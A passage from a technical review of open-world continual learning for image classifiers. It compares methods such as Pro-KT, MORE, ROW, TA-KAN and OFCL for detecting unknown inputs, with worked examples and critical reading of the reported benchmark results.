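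*Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer*, the 2025 paper that introduced HoliTrans, adds to the doubt. It shares three authors with the Pro-KT paper and again reports an FPR of 39.7% for Pro-KT on CIFAR-100, but an AUROC of only 74.5%. An AUROC computed from decisions with that FPR and a TPR of 88.7% would have exactly this value. The test setup was different, so this doesn't correct the earlier result, but the 92.7% is still not a reliable measure of how well Pro-KT separates known from unknown inputs. The FPR is the better evidence that the task identity helps.

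### Using only the boundaries from training

TOOD, the method that ElAraby and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects differences in level without being told the task of a test input. It splits the energy score into one part per task, where C_t is the set of classes in task t:

E_t(x) = log Σ_{c ∈ C_t} exp(z_c(x))

In its simpler version, it then shifts these energies so that all tasks have the same average on their own known inputs, and takes the highest:

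S(x) = max_t [E_t(x) + μ_ref − μ_t]

Here μ_t is the average of E_t over stored or held-out examples of task t, and μ_ref is the average for the latest task. The example above shows how this works if B is the latest task and the averages are 10 for A and 6 for B. The method lowers every A energy by 4:

| Input | A energy | B energy | A energy after the shift | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, known | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
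| A, unknown | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B, known | 3 | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| B, unknown | 3 | 4 | −1 | 4 |

The pooled AUROC rises from 3/4 to 1, although the model is never given the task an input belongs to. This works because each input has a high energy for only one task. If A's unknown input had a B energy of 7 instead of 2, it would score higher than both known inputs.

ElAraby and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with outside datasets as unknowns. Besides three of the learners from the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, they used LwF and DER, which is a replay method. In these experiments they also added half the gap between the two highest shifted energies to the score. The AUROC values, averaged over the whole sequence, were:

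| Learner | Softmax maximum | Energy score | Shifted task energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| DER | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| WA | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

The improvement over the energy score ranged from 0.2 points with WA to 8.1 with DER. But with DER, the softmax maximum did almost as well without any task information. Softmax does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so a developer could have avoided most of the problem by choosing that score.

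Knowing the task boundaries was not enough by itself. When ElAraby and colleagues divided each task's energy by its spread without moving the tasks to a common level, AUROC was 3.6 points below that of the ordinary energy score, while the full method was 3.1 points above it.

### Can an unknown input have a task identity?

*Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* argues that a model cannot know task identities in an open world, because unknown inputs may appear at random among the known ones. For example, if a model has learned cats and dogs as one task and birds as another, a photograph of a motorbike belongs to neither, so it has no correct task identity. Labelling it "neither task" would reveal that it is unknown, which is what the model is supposed to detect.

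The paper therefore defines four scenarios, none of which provides the task identity. They differ in whether known classes return with a changed appearance and whether unknown classes return before the model learns them:

| Scenario | Known classes return | Unknown classes return | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINO | no | no | identifying species |
| CIRO | no | yes | self-driving cars |
| KINO | yes | no | recommending online content |
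| KIRO | yes | yes | surveillance |

The first two letters stand for "class-incremental" or "knowledge-incremental", and the last two for "non-repetitive open" or "repetitive open" inputs. In a knowledge-incremental sequence, a robot might learn golden retrievers as dogs in one task and labradors as dogs in another, so even a correct label of "dog" doesn't show which task the input came from.

The main results cover only CIRO and KIRO, on different datasets, so they do not show how much difficulty each change adds. Some comparisons also look wrong. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 9.2% for the maximum logit of RanPAC, a learner built on a pretrained network, which means unknown inputs almost always scored higher than known ones. If the score had the wrong sign, reversing it would give 90.8%, better than the 85.8% reported for HoliTrans.

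The objection is convincing when a task is an arbitrary group of classes, as in CIFAR-100. It is weaker when tasks correspond to places, sensors or users, because the context can reveal the task without revealing the class. *H2ST* (Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) describes a medical system that first learns to classify lung X-rays and then liver CT scans. The paper assumes the system must predict the task identity, but a hospital would normally know which machine produced an image. A lung X-ray showing a disease the system has not learned belongs to an unknown class but a known task.

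In this system the task identity is also necessary for classification, because both tasks include the labels "normal" and "abnormal". Similarly, the tasks in the KIRO test show the same 25 known object classes under different conditions and against different backgrounds, so a robot that knows where it is might be able to supply the task identity.

Context seems most likely to be available when tasks come from different sources, which is also when their score levels are likely to differ most. The larger gain on the five datasets fits this, but that test doesn't match the hospital example because its unknowns came from the next dataset, so pictures of clothing could appear in a test of birds. In practice, if we knew which images came from the bird source, we would probably also know that the clothing pictures didn't. A closer test would use held-out classes from each source, such as a few lung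 diseases, as that task's unknowns.

Task identity can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. In the example with tasks A and B, a wrong identity causes the model to accept A's unknown input and reject B's known one. If the identity is wrong for 10% of each kind of input, the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 5%. Using B's threshold for everything gives a TPR of 100% but an FPR of 50%.

### One threshold, one per task or one per class?

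More specific thresholds can follow differences in score level more closely, but each one has fewer examples behind it. Suppose a developer has 2,000 held-out images, spread evenly over 100 classes in ten tasks, and wants to reject about 5% of known inputs:

| | Single threshold | One per task | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to choose the threshold | nothing | task identity | predicted class |
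| Held-out images per threshold | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the actual rejection rate | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |

A single threshold is most precise for all tasks together, but it can still reject far more than 5% of inputs from an old task. Tang and colleagues note that tasks may need very different rejection strengths, which makes hand-set thresholds unreliable.

Per-class thresholds, as in SHELS, can also correct differences within a task. They don't require the task identity because the model uses the threshold of the class it predicts. But a wrong prediction leads to the wrong threshold. If recency bias makes the model label a cat as a bird, it will apply the bird threshold to the cat. Knowing the correct task would prevent this error.

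When ElAraby and colleagues split each task's classes into smaller groups, AUROC fell by only 0.5 points on average across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and five learners. But AUROC only measures how well inputs are ranked, so thresholds set from very few examples could still be unreliable.

Predicted classes could also make the comparison for Pro-KT fairer. If each class belongs to only one task, the predicted class points to a task and therefore to a stored threshold. In the example, a model that mistook A's unknown input for A's known class would apply the threshold of 9 and correctly reject it. Li and colleagues instead compared using the true task identity with using the latest threshold for every input. Because neither option uses the predicted class to choose a threshold, their results may overstate how much a developer gains from being told the task.

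## Can the model work out the task for itself?

A class-incremental model receives no task identity, so it cannot use one to pick a threshold, as Pro-KT does when the task identity is provided. It can still estimate the task from the input. This estimate is closely tied to detecting unknowns, because part of deciding that a photograph belongs with birds is deciding that it does not belong with cats and dogs.

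### Splitting the probability of a class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the probability of a class into two factors:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is all that a task-incremental model needs, and the second is task prediction. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 0.6 probability of belonging to the task with cats and dogs, and a 0.9 probability of showing a cat if it belongs to that task. The probability of "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

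Every softmax classifier contains both factors, the task probability and the class probability within that task, even if nobody designed it to predict tasks. If cat and dog belong to the same task and the classifier's probabilities are 0.54 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.40 for bird, the probability of the cat and dog task is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6. The probability of cat within that task is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9.

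The cross-entropy losses add because the probabilities multiply. For a photograph of a cat, −log 0.54 = −log 0.9 − log 0.6, or 0.62 = 0.11 + 0.51. Most of this loss comes from uncertainty about the task.

The split assumes that no input belongs to two classes or two tasks, and that every test input belongs to a task the model has learned. If dogs appear in two tasks, Kim and colleagues assign them to the earlier task and treat the later photographs as extra training data for it. They analyse a finished model, however it was trained, and don't address how to train a good one.

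### How task prediction depends on detection

Suppose each task k also has its own detector, which gives a probability q_k(x) that x belongs to that task. These are separate judgements, so they need not add up to one. The detector's loss is −log q_k(x) for inputs from its own task and −log(1 − q_k(x)) for inputs from other learned tasks. Kim and colleagues proved that task prediction and detection limit each other:

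- If the task-prediction loss for an input is at most δ, using the task probabilities as detectors gives every detector a loss of at most δ.
- If each detector has a loss of at most δ_k, dividing each q_k by their sum gives task probabilities with a loss of at most e^(δ_m) Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k)), where m is the true task.

Good detection and good within-task prediction are together sufficient for good classification, because the total loss is the sum of two small losses. Good detection is necessary in a weaker sense, because a good classifier doesn't need a separate component for it. If the classifier's total loss is at most η, its probabilities can be used as a within-task predictor, a task predictor and a detector for each task, each with a loss of at most η. For example, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.54 must give the cat's task at least 0.54 and all other tasks together at most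 0.46.

The sufficiency guarantee weakens as the number of tasks grows. If every detector assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right answer, the true task's probability is 0.95 with two tasks, 0.68 with ten and 0.16 with a hundred, because the small probabilities from the wrong tasks add up.

The theorems also concern probabilities, and a high AUROC for each detector does not guarantee that the model picks the right task. Suppose the detector for cats and dogs gives cats 0.4 and birds 0.3, while the detector for birds gives birds 0.9 and cats 0.5. Both have an AUROC of 1, yet the model assigns every cat to the bird task, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. The difference in score level between tasks therefore causes wrong labels as well as wrong rejections.

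*Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better detection leads to better classification. Kim and colleagues applied ODIN to 13 learners already trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, and used AUROC to measure how well each task's outputs separated its own test images from those of the other tasks. AUROC and classification accuracy moved in the same direction for 12 of the 13. For LwF, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8% while AUROC fell by about a point. Kim and colleagues explain that ODIN's temperature happened to correct LwF's bias towards later tasks.

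Across different learners, a higher AUROC does not always come with higher accuracy. Before ODIN is applied, the replay method A-GEM has an AUROC of 78.0% and an accuracy of 9.3%, while PASS, which stores no images, has 69.9% and 33.0%. Differences in score level could explain why A-GEM separates tasks fairly well one at a time but chooses among them badly.

### Why task probabilities leave no room for "none"

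All of this concerns inputs from learned tasks, a case Kim and colleagues call closed-world detection. Rejecting a motorbike when no learned task included motorbikes is a different problem. Task probabilities add up to one, so the model has to assign the motorbike to some task, just as softmax makes it assign the motorbike to some class.

*Open-World Continual Learning* adds a reject option by treating "none" as one more task. If R(x) is the product of 1 − q_k(x) over all tasks, then

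P(none | x) = R(x) / (Σ_k q_k(x) + R(x))

and each task's probability is q_k(x) divided by the same sum. Two photographs show the difference:

| Photograph | Detector for cats and dogs | Detector for birds | Task probabilities without "none" | Task probabilities with "none" | P(none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.64 and 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Motorbike | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.97 |

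Without the extra option, the two photographs look the same, because normalising discards the fact that both detectors rejected the motorbike.

Kim and colleagues extended their theorems to this case, but the detectors must now also have a low loss on inputs from classes that no task has covered. Data from the known classes cannot confirm that they do. For example, a detector trained only to distinguish dogs from birds may rely on fur and feathers, and would then accept a wolf as a dog as readily as it accepts a labrador.

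P(none) also depends on the number of tasks. Suppose every detector gives an unknown input a probability of only 0.05 of belonging to its task. P(none) is then 0.54 with ten tasks, 0.26 with twenty and 0.001 with a hundred, so a threshold on it would have to change as tasks are added.

*Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule in one of its proofs. The model goes through the tasks in order, and the first detector that accepts the input supplies the class. If every detector rejects it, the answer is "unknown". As with a separate test for each class, every added task gives an unknown input another chance to be accepted.

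The same work examines whether class-incremental learning is possible in principle. Doing well on each task when it is learned is not enough. A classifier could squash all its class scores into the range from 0 to 1 and then add the task number, so that the newest task's classes always score highest. It would classify every new task as well as before but get every old class wrong. Kim and colleagues proved that detectors which reject other tasks' inputs solve this problem, but the error bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks if all tasks are equally common.

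The proof assumes that training never causes forgetting within a task, that the available classifiers can reach zero error, and that detection is learnable. For the last assumption, it relies on a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, who showed learnability only under restrictive conditions. The result therefore leaves the hardest part of the problem to detection.

### Models built on the theory

Earlier attempts to predict the task did poorly. SupSup, which finds a separate subnetwork for each task, and iTAML both assume that test images arrive in batches from a single task. Kim and colleagues report that when images were tested one at a time on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, SupSup was 11.8% accurate and iTAML 33.5%. iCaRL, which makes no separate task prediction, was 51.4% accurate.

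Kim and colleagues combine a detector for each task with a method that prevents forgetting. One such method, HAT ("hard attention to the task"), learns which neurons each task needs and blocks later changes to the connections between them. Each task therefore keeps its own route through a shared network, and the model runs every test image through all the routes.

In their simplest design, which stores no old images, Kim and colleagues trained each route with CSI, a detection method that uses rotated copies of the training images as extra classes. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy rose from 41.1% with ordinary HAT to 63.3%. When the model was told the task, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.0%. Dividing accuracy without the task by accuracy with it shows that, among the images the model could classify when told the task, it found the right task for 49% with ordinary HAT and 69% with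 CSI. Better task prediction therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

MORE, short for "multi-head model for continual learning via OOD replay", uses a replay buffer and a frozen pretrained network with small trainable modules. Kim and colleagues pretrained this network on 611 ImageNet classes after removing 389 that resembled classes in the tests. MORE then works as follows:

1. Each task gets its own output layer, with one output per class and one for "none of these classes".
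2. MORE trains this layer on the new task's images and on buffer images from earlier tasks, which it labels "none of these". HAT protects the routes of earlier tasks.
3. In the CIFAR tests, MORE also updates the output layers of earlier tasks, using images from the new task as further examples of "none of these".
4. It stores the average features of each class and one covariance matrix per task.
5. At test time, it multiplies each class probability by one divided by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average in that task. The highest product gives the class and also serves as the familiarity score.

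MORE takes all its "none of these" examples from known classes, so it needs no labelled unknowns. Each output layer can assign most of its probability to "none of these", so an unknown object such as a motorbike can get a low probability for every class. After the first task, though, the buffer holds no images from other tasks, so the "none of these" output has had no training examples.

MORE's buffer held 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the larger datasets. With 384 features, 100 classes and ten tasks, the averages and covariance matrices add about 1.5 million numbers. These statistics should stay valid as long as HAT keeps each task's features fixed.

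The tests covered CIFAR-10 in five tasks, CIFAR-100 in ten and twenty, and TinyImageNet in five and ten. For detection, the unknowns were the classes of all future tasks. The table shows averages over the five tests for some of the 14 learners, all with the same pretrained network:

| Learner | Accuracy after the last task | AUROC, averaged over steps |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| PASS | 68.3% | 78.3% |
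| DER++ (replay) | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| iCaRL | 66.1% | 76.1% |
| SupSup | 62.7% | 80.9% |
| HAT | 62.7% | 80.5% |
| MUC (no replay) | 58.8% | 81.0% |

MORE classifies much better than HAT, on which it builds, but its lead in detection is under two points. Even that lead may come partly from the detection score, since MORE used its distance-weighted product while the others used the softmax maximum. MUC had a higher AUROC than MORE on both TinyImageNet tests. However, MORE makes good use of a small buffer. Halving the buffer lowered its average accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.7 for DER++.

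*Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer*, the HoliTrans paper, retested MORE on CIFAR-100 with a different pretrained network. MORE's AUROC was 71.7%, about ten points lower than in the original ten-task test, and it accepted 49.2% of unknown images. On the paper's other dataset, MORE's accuracy equals its AUROC, and the same is true of HoliTrans, so the AUROC may again come from accept-or-reject decisions. If so, the drop does not show that MORE ranks inputs worse than Kim and colleagues found.

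ROW, named after replay, out-of-distribution detection and within-task prediction, follows the two-factor formula more closely. It gives each task two output layers on the same features, one for detection and one for classification. ROW first trains the detection layer together with the features, using buffer images as examples of "none of these". It then freezes the features and trains the classification layer to tell the task's own classes apart. Finally, it adjusts all the detection layers using the buffer. Like MORE, it stores class averages and a measure of how the features vary.

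Kim and colleagues report an average accuracy of 73.7% for ROW on the same five tests, about two points above MORE. The gain came from the CIFAR tests and was below 0.2 points on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, removing the separate class layer lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 72.3%, and also removing the distance factor lowered it to 67.5%. The distance factor, which uses stored feature statistics, thus mattered more than the separate class layer.

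ROW also shows that a model can lose accuracy on old tasks without forgetting in the usual sense. In that test, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 8 points after the model had learned them, although HAT kept their routes unchanged. Since the ranking of classes within a task stays fixed, the model must now be assigning each newly mislabelled image to the wrong task.

The evaluation of ROW measures accuracy and forgetting, not how well it rejects unseen classes. ROW's task probabilities add up to one, so they are not enough on their own to reject unseen classes. A developer could put a threshold on the detection scores before normalisation, or add a "none" option, as above.

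In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that an ordinary detector is a poor choice for predicting the task because it doesn't use information available to a continual learner, such as replay data and the other learned tasks. Their method, TPL, uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well an input fits one task with how well it fits the alternatives.

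Suppose an oddly posed cat has a density of 0.02 under the cats-and-dogs task and 0.001 under the other tasks, while a bird has densities of 0.03 and 0.3. The bird fits the cats-and-dogs task better than the cat does if we compare only the first density. Dividing the first density by the second gives 20 for the cat and 0.1 for the bird, which correctly ranks the cat higher.

The same property is a weakness for unseen classes. A motorbike with densities of 0.0002 and 0.00001 also has a ratio of 20, although it fits nothing the model has learned. The ratio alone cannot reject it, so better task prediction does not guarantee better rejection of unknowns.

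### Can detection and classification be treated separately?

The HoliTrans paper sets out to refute the view that detecting unknowns and classifying known inputs are "orthogonal", meaning that neither affects the other. It attributes this view to Kim and colleagues, but their 2022 theory does not support that reading. They write that when a model learns within-task and task prediction together, the two losses depend on each other, and that how they do so varies with the implementation.

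The within-task and task-prediction losses add exactly to the class loss, but they aren't independent. If training raises the within-task probability of a cat from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowers its task probability from 0.6 to 0.5, the class probability falls from 0.54 to 0.475, even though the losses add exactly both before and after. Both probabilities also describe how known inputs are classified. When Kim and colleagues add "none" as an option, it shares a denominator with the task probabilities, so changing the score for "none" also changes the probabilities used for classification.

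HoliTrans's own evidence against separation is weak. The paper plots the scores of four continual learners in its four scenarios and finds that known and unknown inputs get similar scores, while classification gets worse in the harder scenarios. Both problems may have a common cause, such as poor features. The paper also reports that standard detection scores fail when added to continual learners, but the scores may have had the wrong sign in those comparisons.

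Across MORE and the 13 learners compared with it, the correlation between average accuracy and average AUROC works out at 0.89, or 0.65 without the two weakest learners. Learners that classify well therefore tend to detect unknowns well, although HAT, SupSup and MUC detected them better than several more accurate learners did.

After training, a developer can still improve the score used to detect unseen classes without changing any predicted class, as BER does. This does not work for the detectors in MORE or ROW, which help choose the class, so any change to them can also change the predicted class.

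HoliTrans is an example of partial separation. It passes pretrained features through a random projection, which the paper tests at several sizes. On CIFAR-100, reducing the projection size from 10,000 to 1,250 raised AUROC from 82.5% to 87.6%, while accuracy rose only from 85.1% to 85.6%.

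## How far do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Many recent methods start from a large pretrained network and keep its weights frozen. Freezing removes one source of forgetting, but the classifier that uses the network's features still has to learn the tasks in sequence.

### What freezing the network protects

With frozen features, stored class averages and covariances stay correct throughout the sequence.

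Even when the features stay fixed, training on new classes can change the classifier's scores for old ones. Suppose the cat weights are (3, 0) and a cat photograph has features (2, 1), which gives a cat logit of 6. Training on a bird photograph with features (1, 3) subtracts a multiple of those features from the cat weights. If the multiple is 0.3, the weights become (2.7, −0.9) and the cat photograph's logit falls to 4.5. A threshold of 5 set after the first task now rejects the photograph as unknown.

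Many methods also train prompts or small modules inside the frozen network, and these can change the features that reach the classifier. In *REAL-OW*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such modules without replay for open-world object detection, where a model has to find known and unknown objects within an image. The features of known objects spread out as tasks were added, so the method divides the Mahalanobis distance by a factor that grows with the spread. After two tasks, the model found 26.9% of unknown objects with the scaled distance and 25.1% with the ordinary one. The gap was already 2.2 points after the first task, so changes in the features between tasks cannot fully explain it.

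Accurate class averages don't guarantee good detection either. Udayangani and colleagues tested a classifier that compares each input with stored class averages on twenty tasks of bird photographs. It was the most accurate in the comparison, at 81.4%, but its FPR95 was 76.4%. An ordinary linear classifier was only 61.7% accurate but had a lower FPR95, at 67.9%.

### A classifier with a different width for each task

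Udayangani and colleagues designed their own method, TA-KAN ("task-adaptive KAN"), to reduce the classifier's bias towards recent tasks without storing old images. It builds on the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a separate curve for each input instead of a single weight. The classifier replaces each feature z with several values, one for each of a row of evenly spaced centres c_i, and applies a linear layer to the results:

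φ_i(z) = exp(−(z − c_i)² / (2σ²))

Each value is large only when z is close to its centre, so training on a bird changes the weights for centres near the bird's feature values and leaves the others almost unchanged.

The width σ controls how local these changes are. At a distance of one spacing s from a centre, the value is 0.61 if σ = s but only 0.14 if σ = s/2. Narrow widths help separate an old class from unknown inputs that lie close to it, but they also make the classifier less tolerant of variation within the class. TA-KAN therefore uses narrower widths for older tasks. For task t of N, the width is σ = α_t s, with

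α_t = α_min + (1 − α_min)(t − 1)/(N − 1)

With five tasks and α_min = 0.5, the values of α_t are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. They do not change during training, so the first task has narrow widths even while it is the newest. The schedule also requires knowing the number of tasks in advance, although a developer could give any extra tasks a value of 1.

During training, TA-KAN uses the true task identity to select the width. The prompts have learned keys, as in Pro-KT. At test time, each input, including an unknown one, gets the width of the task whose key is most similar to the input's features from the frozen network.

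The familiarity score uses the same similarity:

S(x) = p_max(x) · (1 + highest cosine similarity to any key) / 2

Suppose a motorbike has a p_max of 0.9 and a highest similarity of 0.2, while a cat has 0.7 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.54 and 0.63, so the cat ranks higher even though the classifier is more confident about the motorbike.

The tests used bird photographs, ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100, with the next task as the unknowns and three random class orders. All the classifiers used the same type of frozen transformer, ViT-B/16. The table compares an ordinary KAN classifier, scored by p_max, with the full method at the last test:

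| Test | AUROC, KAN | AUROC, full method | FPR95, KAN | FPR95, full method | Accuracy, KAN | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 5 tasks | 83.5% | 86.4% | 59.7% | 48.7% | 81.6% | 80.9% |
| Birds, 10 tasks | 80.5% | 82.0% | 71.1% | 68.3% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Birds, 20 tasks | 81.9% | 84.8% | 59.7% | 50.5% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | 84.8% | 85.9% | 42.5% | 39.7% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
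| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 85.6% | 86.9% | 43.0% | 40.0% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | 85.4% | 86.1% | 44.0% | 42.6% | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-R, 40 tasks | 84.6% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 89.7% | 91.3% | 37.3% | 34.5% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 88.3% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 39.7% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 86.8% | 87.9% | 45.1% | 43.9% | 84.8% | 84.0% |

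The full method improved detection in every test but usually slightly reduced accuracy. Even in its best result, a model set to accept 95% of known inputs also accepts about a third of unknown ones. The paper's headline 12.57% reduction in false positive rate on birds is relative, and corresponds to an average drop of 7.7 percentage points.

Pro-KT and MORE had a lower AUROC and a higher FPR than the full method in all ten tests, although MORE had a buffer of 1,000 images. He and Zhu's correction for recency bias, applied to the KAN classifier, performed better than these two. With five CIFAR-100 tasks, it outperformed the full method on both measures, with an AUROC of 92.2% and an FPR95 of 34.0%.

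The ablation, averaged over the three bird tests, shows where the gains came from:

| Classifier | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.8% | 68.7% | 68.0% |
| KAN | 82.0% | 63.5% | 78.4% |
| KAN, narrow for every task | 82.3% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| KAN, widths learned in training | 81.5% | 64.7% | 78.2% |
| KAN with key similarity | 82.8% | 58.5% | 78.4% |
| TA-KAN | 83.9% | 58.0% | 78.0% |
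| TA-KAN with key similarity | 84.4% | 55.8% | 78.0% |

Replacing the linear classifier with a KAN raised AUROC more than the task-dependent widths did. An ordinary multilayer classifier with as many parameters as the KAN had an AUROC of only 71.2%, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. Key similarity reduced FPR more clearly than it raised AUROC. With a different prompt method, DualPrompt, adding key similarity to TA-KAN lowered AUROC on birds from 81.9% to 80.7%.

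Changing only the score can work as well as the new design. On birds with ten tasks, the ordinary KAN with the maximum logit had an AUROC of 82.7% and an FPR95 of 57.0%, compared with 82.0% and 68.3% for the full method. On ImageNet-R, a linear classifier scored by entropy had a higher AUROC than the full method with five, ten and twenty tasks, although its FPR95 was also higher. The evidence for TA-KAN is therefore strongest on birds with five or twenty tasks, where it beat the ordinary KAN whichever of the tested scores the ordinary KAN used.

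### Learning from five examples per class

New classes often come with few labelled images, which makes their boundaries harder to find. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data*, developed OFCL ("open-world few-shot continual learning") for this case. It works as follows:

1. Much like Pro-KT, OFCL adds matching prompts from a stored bank to each input's features.
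2. It gives each class a sphere in feature space. The training loss pulls examples of the class inside the radius r and pushes examples of the task's other classes beyond r + m, where m is a margin.
3. At test time, it finds the nearest centre and rejects the input if it lies outside that sphere.
4. It groups the rejected inputs into clusters and gives each cluster a sphere and a provisional label. If a class learned later has an overlapping sphere, OFCL merges the two.

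The radius depends on how far away the other classes are, so it can be much larger than the class itself. If the nearest dogs are 6 units from the cat centre and m is 1, the cat radius could be about 5, even if all the cats lie within 2 units of the centre. The model would then accept a motorbike 4 units from the centre as a cat.

The tests began with 100 bird species or 60 classes of MiniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, with plenty of training images. Later tasks added ten species or five MiniImageNet classes at a time, with five images per class. Li and colleagues compared OFCL with eight detection scores, including the softmax maximum and energy, and with 15 learners for accuracy:

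| Test | AUROC, best other score | AUROC, OFCL | FPR, best other score | FPR, OFCL | Final accuracy, best other learner | Final accuracy, OFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 10 added tasks | 61.3% | 69.7% | 92.4% | 70.0% | 64.6% | 68.9% |
| MiniImageNet, 8 added tasks | 59.6% | 76.2% | 89.9% | 71.3% | 85.4% | 87.1% |

The paper does not state the TPR at which these FPR values were measured. They are probably FPR95, because the scores with an AUROC close to 50% have an FPR close to 95%. If so, OFCL still accepts about 70% of unknown inputs when it accepts 95% of known ones.

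Without the prompts, OFCL's AUROC was 67.1% on birds and 70.6% on MiniImageNet, still well above the other scores, so most of its lead probably comes from the spheres. The ablation cannot confirm this, because OFCL cannot reject anything without the stored spheres. The full method's MiniImageNet accuracy is also 65.2% in the ablation but 87.1% in the main results, with no explanation for the difference.

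### Are the unknowns new to the network?

If a network was pretrained on images of motorbikes, it may already have good features for them. Testing it with motorbikes as unknowns therefore doesn't measure how well it rejects a class that was absent from pretraining.

Kim and colleagues avoided this overlap by leaving similar classes out of MORE's pretraining data. They released the network, but *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the list of removed classes is not public. Other studies leave more room for overlap:

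| Study | Pretraining data | Likely overlap with the test unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 611 ImageNet classes | similar classes removed |
| Udayangani and colleagues | not stated | if ImageNet: every ImageNet-R class and many in CIFAR-100 |
| Li and colleagues (OFCL) | not stated | if ImageNet: every MiniImageNet class |
| Bhatti and colleagues | ImageNet for ResNet-50, image–text pairs for CLIP | frogs, ships and trucks |
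| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet without labels | images, but no class labels |

*Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (2022) used MiniImageNet with ImageNet pretraining to test extreme similarity between pretraining and test data. Li and colleagues suggest that such overlap may have helped CPE-CLIP, a competing method that lost less accuracy than OFCL on MiniImageNet. The same objection would apply to OFCL if its network was pretrained on ImageNet.

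Zhang and colleagues pretrained their detector's network with self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the images themselves, to avoid exposing the network early to future unknown classes. They used the same pretraining for every method in the comparison. Self-supervised pretraining hides class names from the network but not the appearance of objects, so unlabelled photographs of motorbikes could still teach it features that make motorbikes easy to separate from cats.

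Overlap between the pretraining data and the new classes does not always inflate results. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) pretrained one ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the classes that later served as new, and found only marginal differences. But that test used a small dataset of office objects and measured accuracy on seen and unseen classes, not rejection of unknowns.

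Exposure to a class can even make it harder to detect if its examples are among those used to define what is familiar. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a class treated as "unknown" had a detection score of 0.326 when it had been included in training and 0.911 when it had been left out, where 0.5 is chance. Overlap can therefore bias a test in either direction, depending on where the class appeared.

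### Why a list of class names is not enough

CLIP and other vision-language models can learn a new class without further training. They compare an image with a text for each class name, such as "a photo of a cat", and choose the class whose text is most similar. A developer can add birds by adding "bird" to the list of names, and the model forgets nothing because it isn't retrained.

The list of class names is always finite, so if "motorbike" isn't on it, the model has to match a motorbike to one of the other names, just as a softmax classifier does. Adding "motorbike" would help, but the developer would have to know in advance that motorbikes might appear.

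Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six such models on ImageNet. They showed each image twice, once with all 1,000 names available and once without the correct name. With the best scoring method for each model, AUROC ranged from 80% to 85%. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct answers, about half of the accepted answers were wrong because the right name was missing. The published counts imply an FPR95 of 53% for the best model and about 69% for CLIP with the softmax score. As in the tests by Aljundi and colleagues, the known group included only correctly classified images, so these figures are probably too favourable.

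Miller and colleagues also found that adding more and more names lowers both accuracy and open-set performance. Names such as "moped" and "scooter" might match some motorbikes, but each extra name also gives the model another chance to mislabel an image of a known class.

Newer methods add negative labels, which are words chosen to match images outside the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) does this with CLIP and no further training. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, the method had an AUROC of 91.8% and an FPR95 of 37.3%. With the roles reversed, AUROC fell to 84.2% and FPR95 rose to 60.1%, likely in part because the list of known class names was longer.

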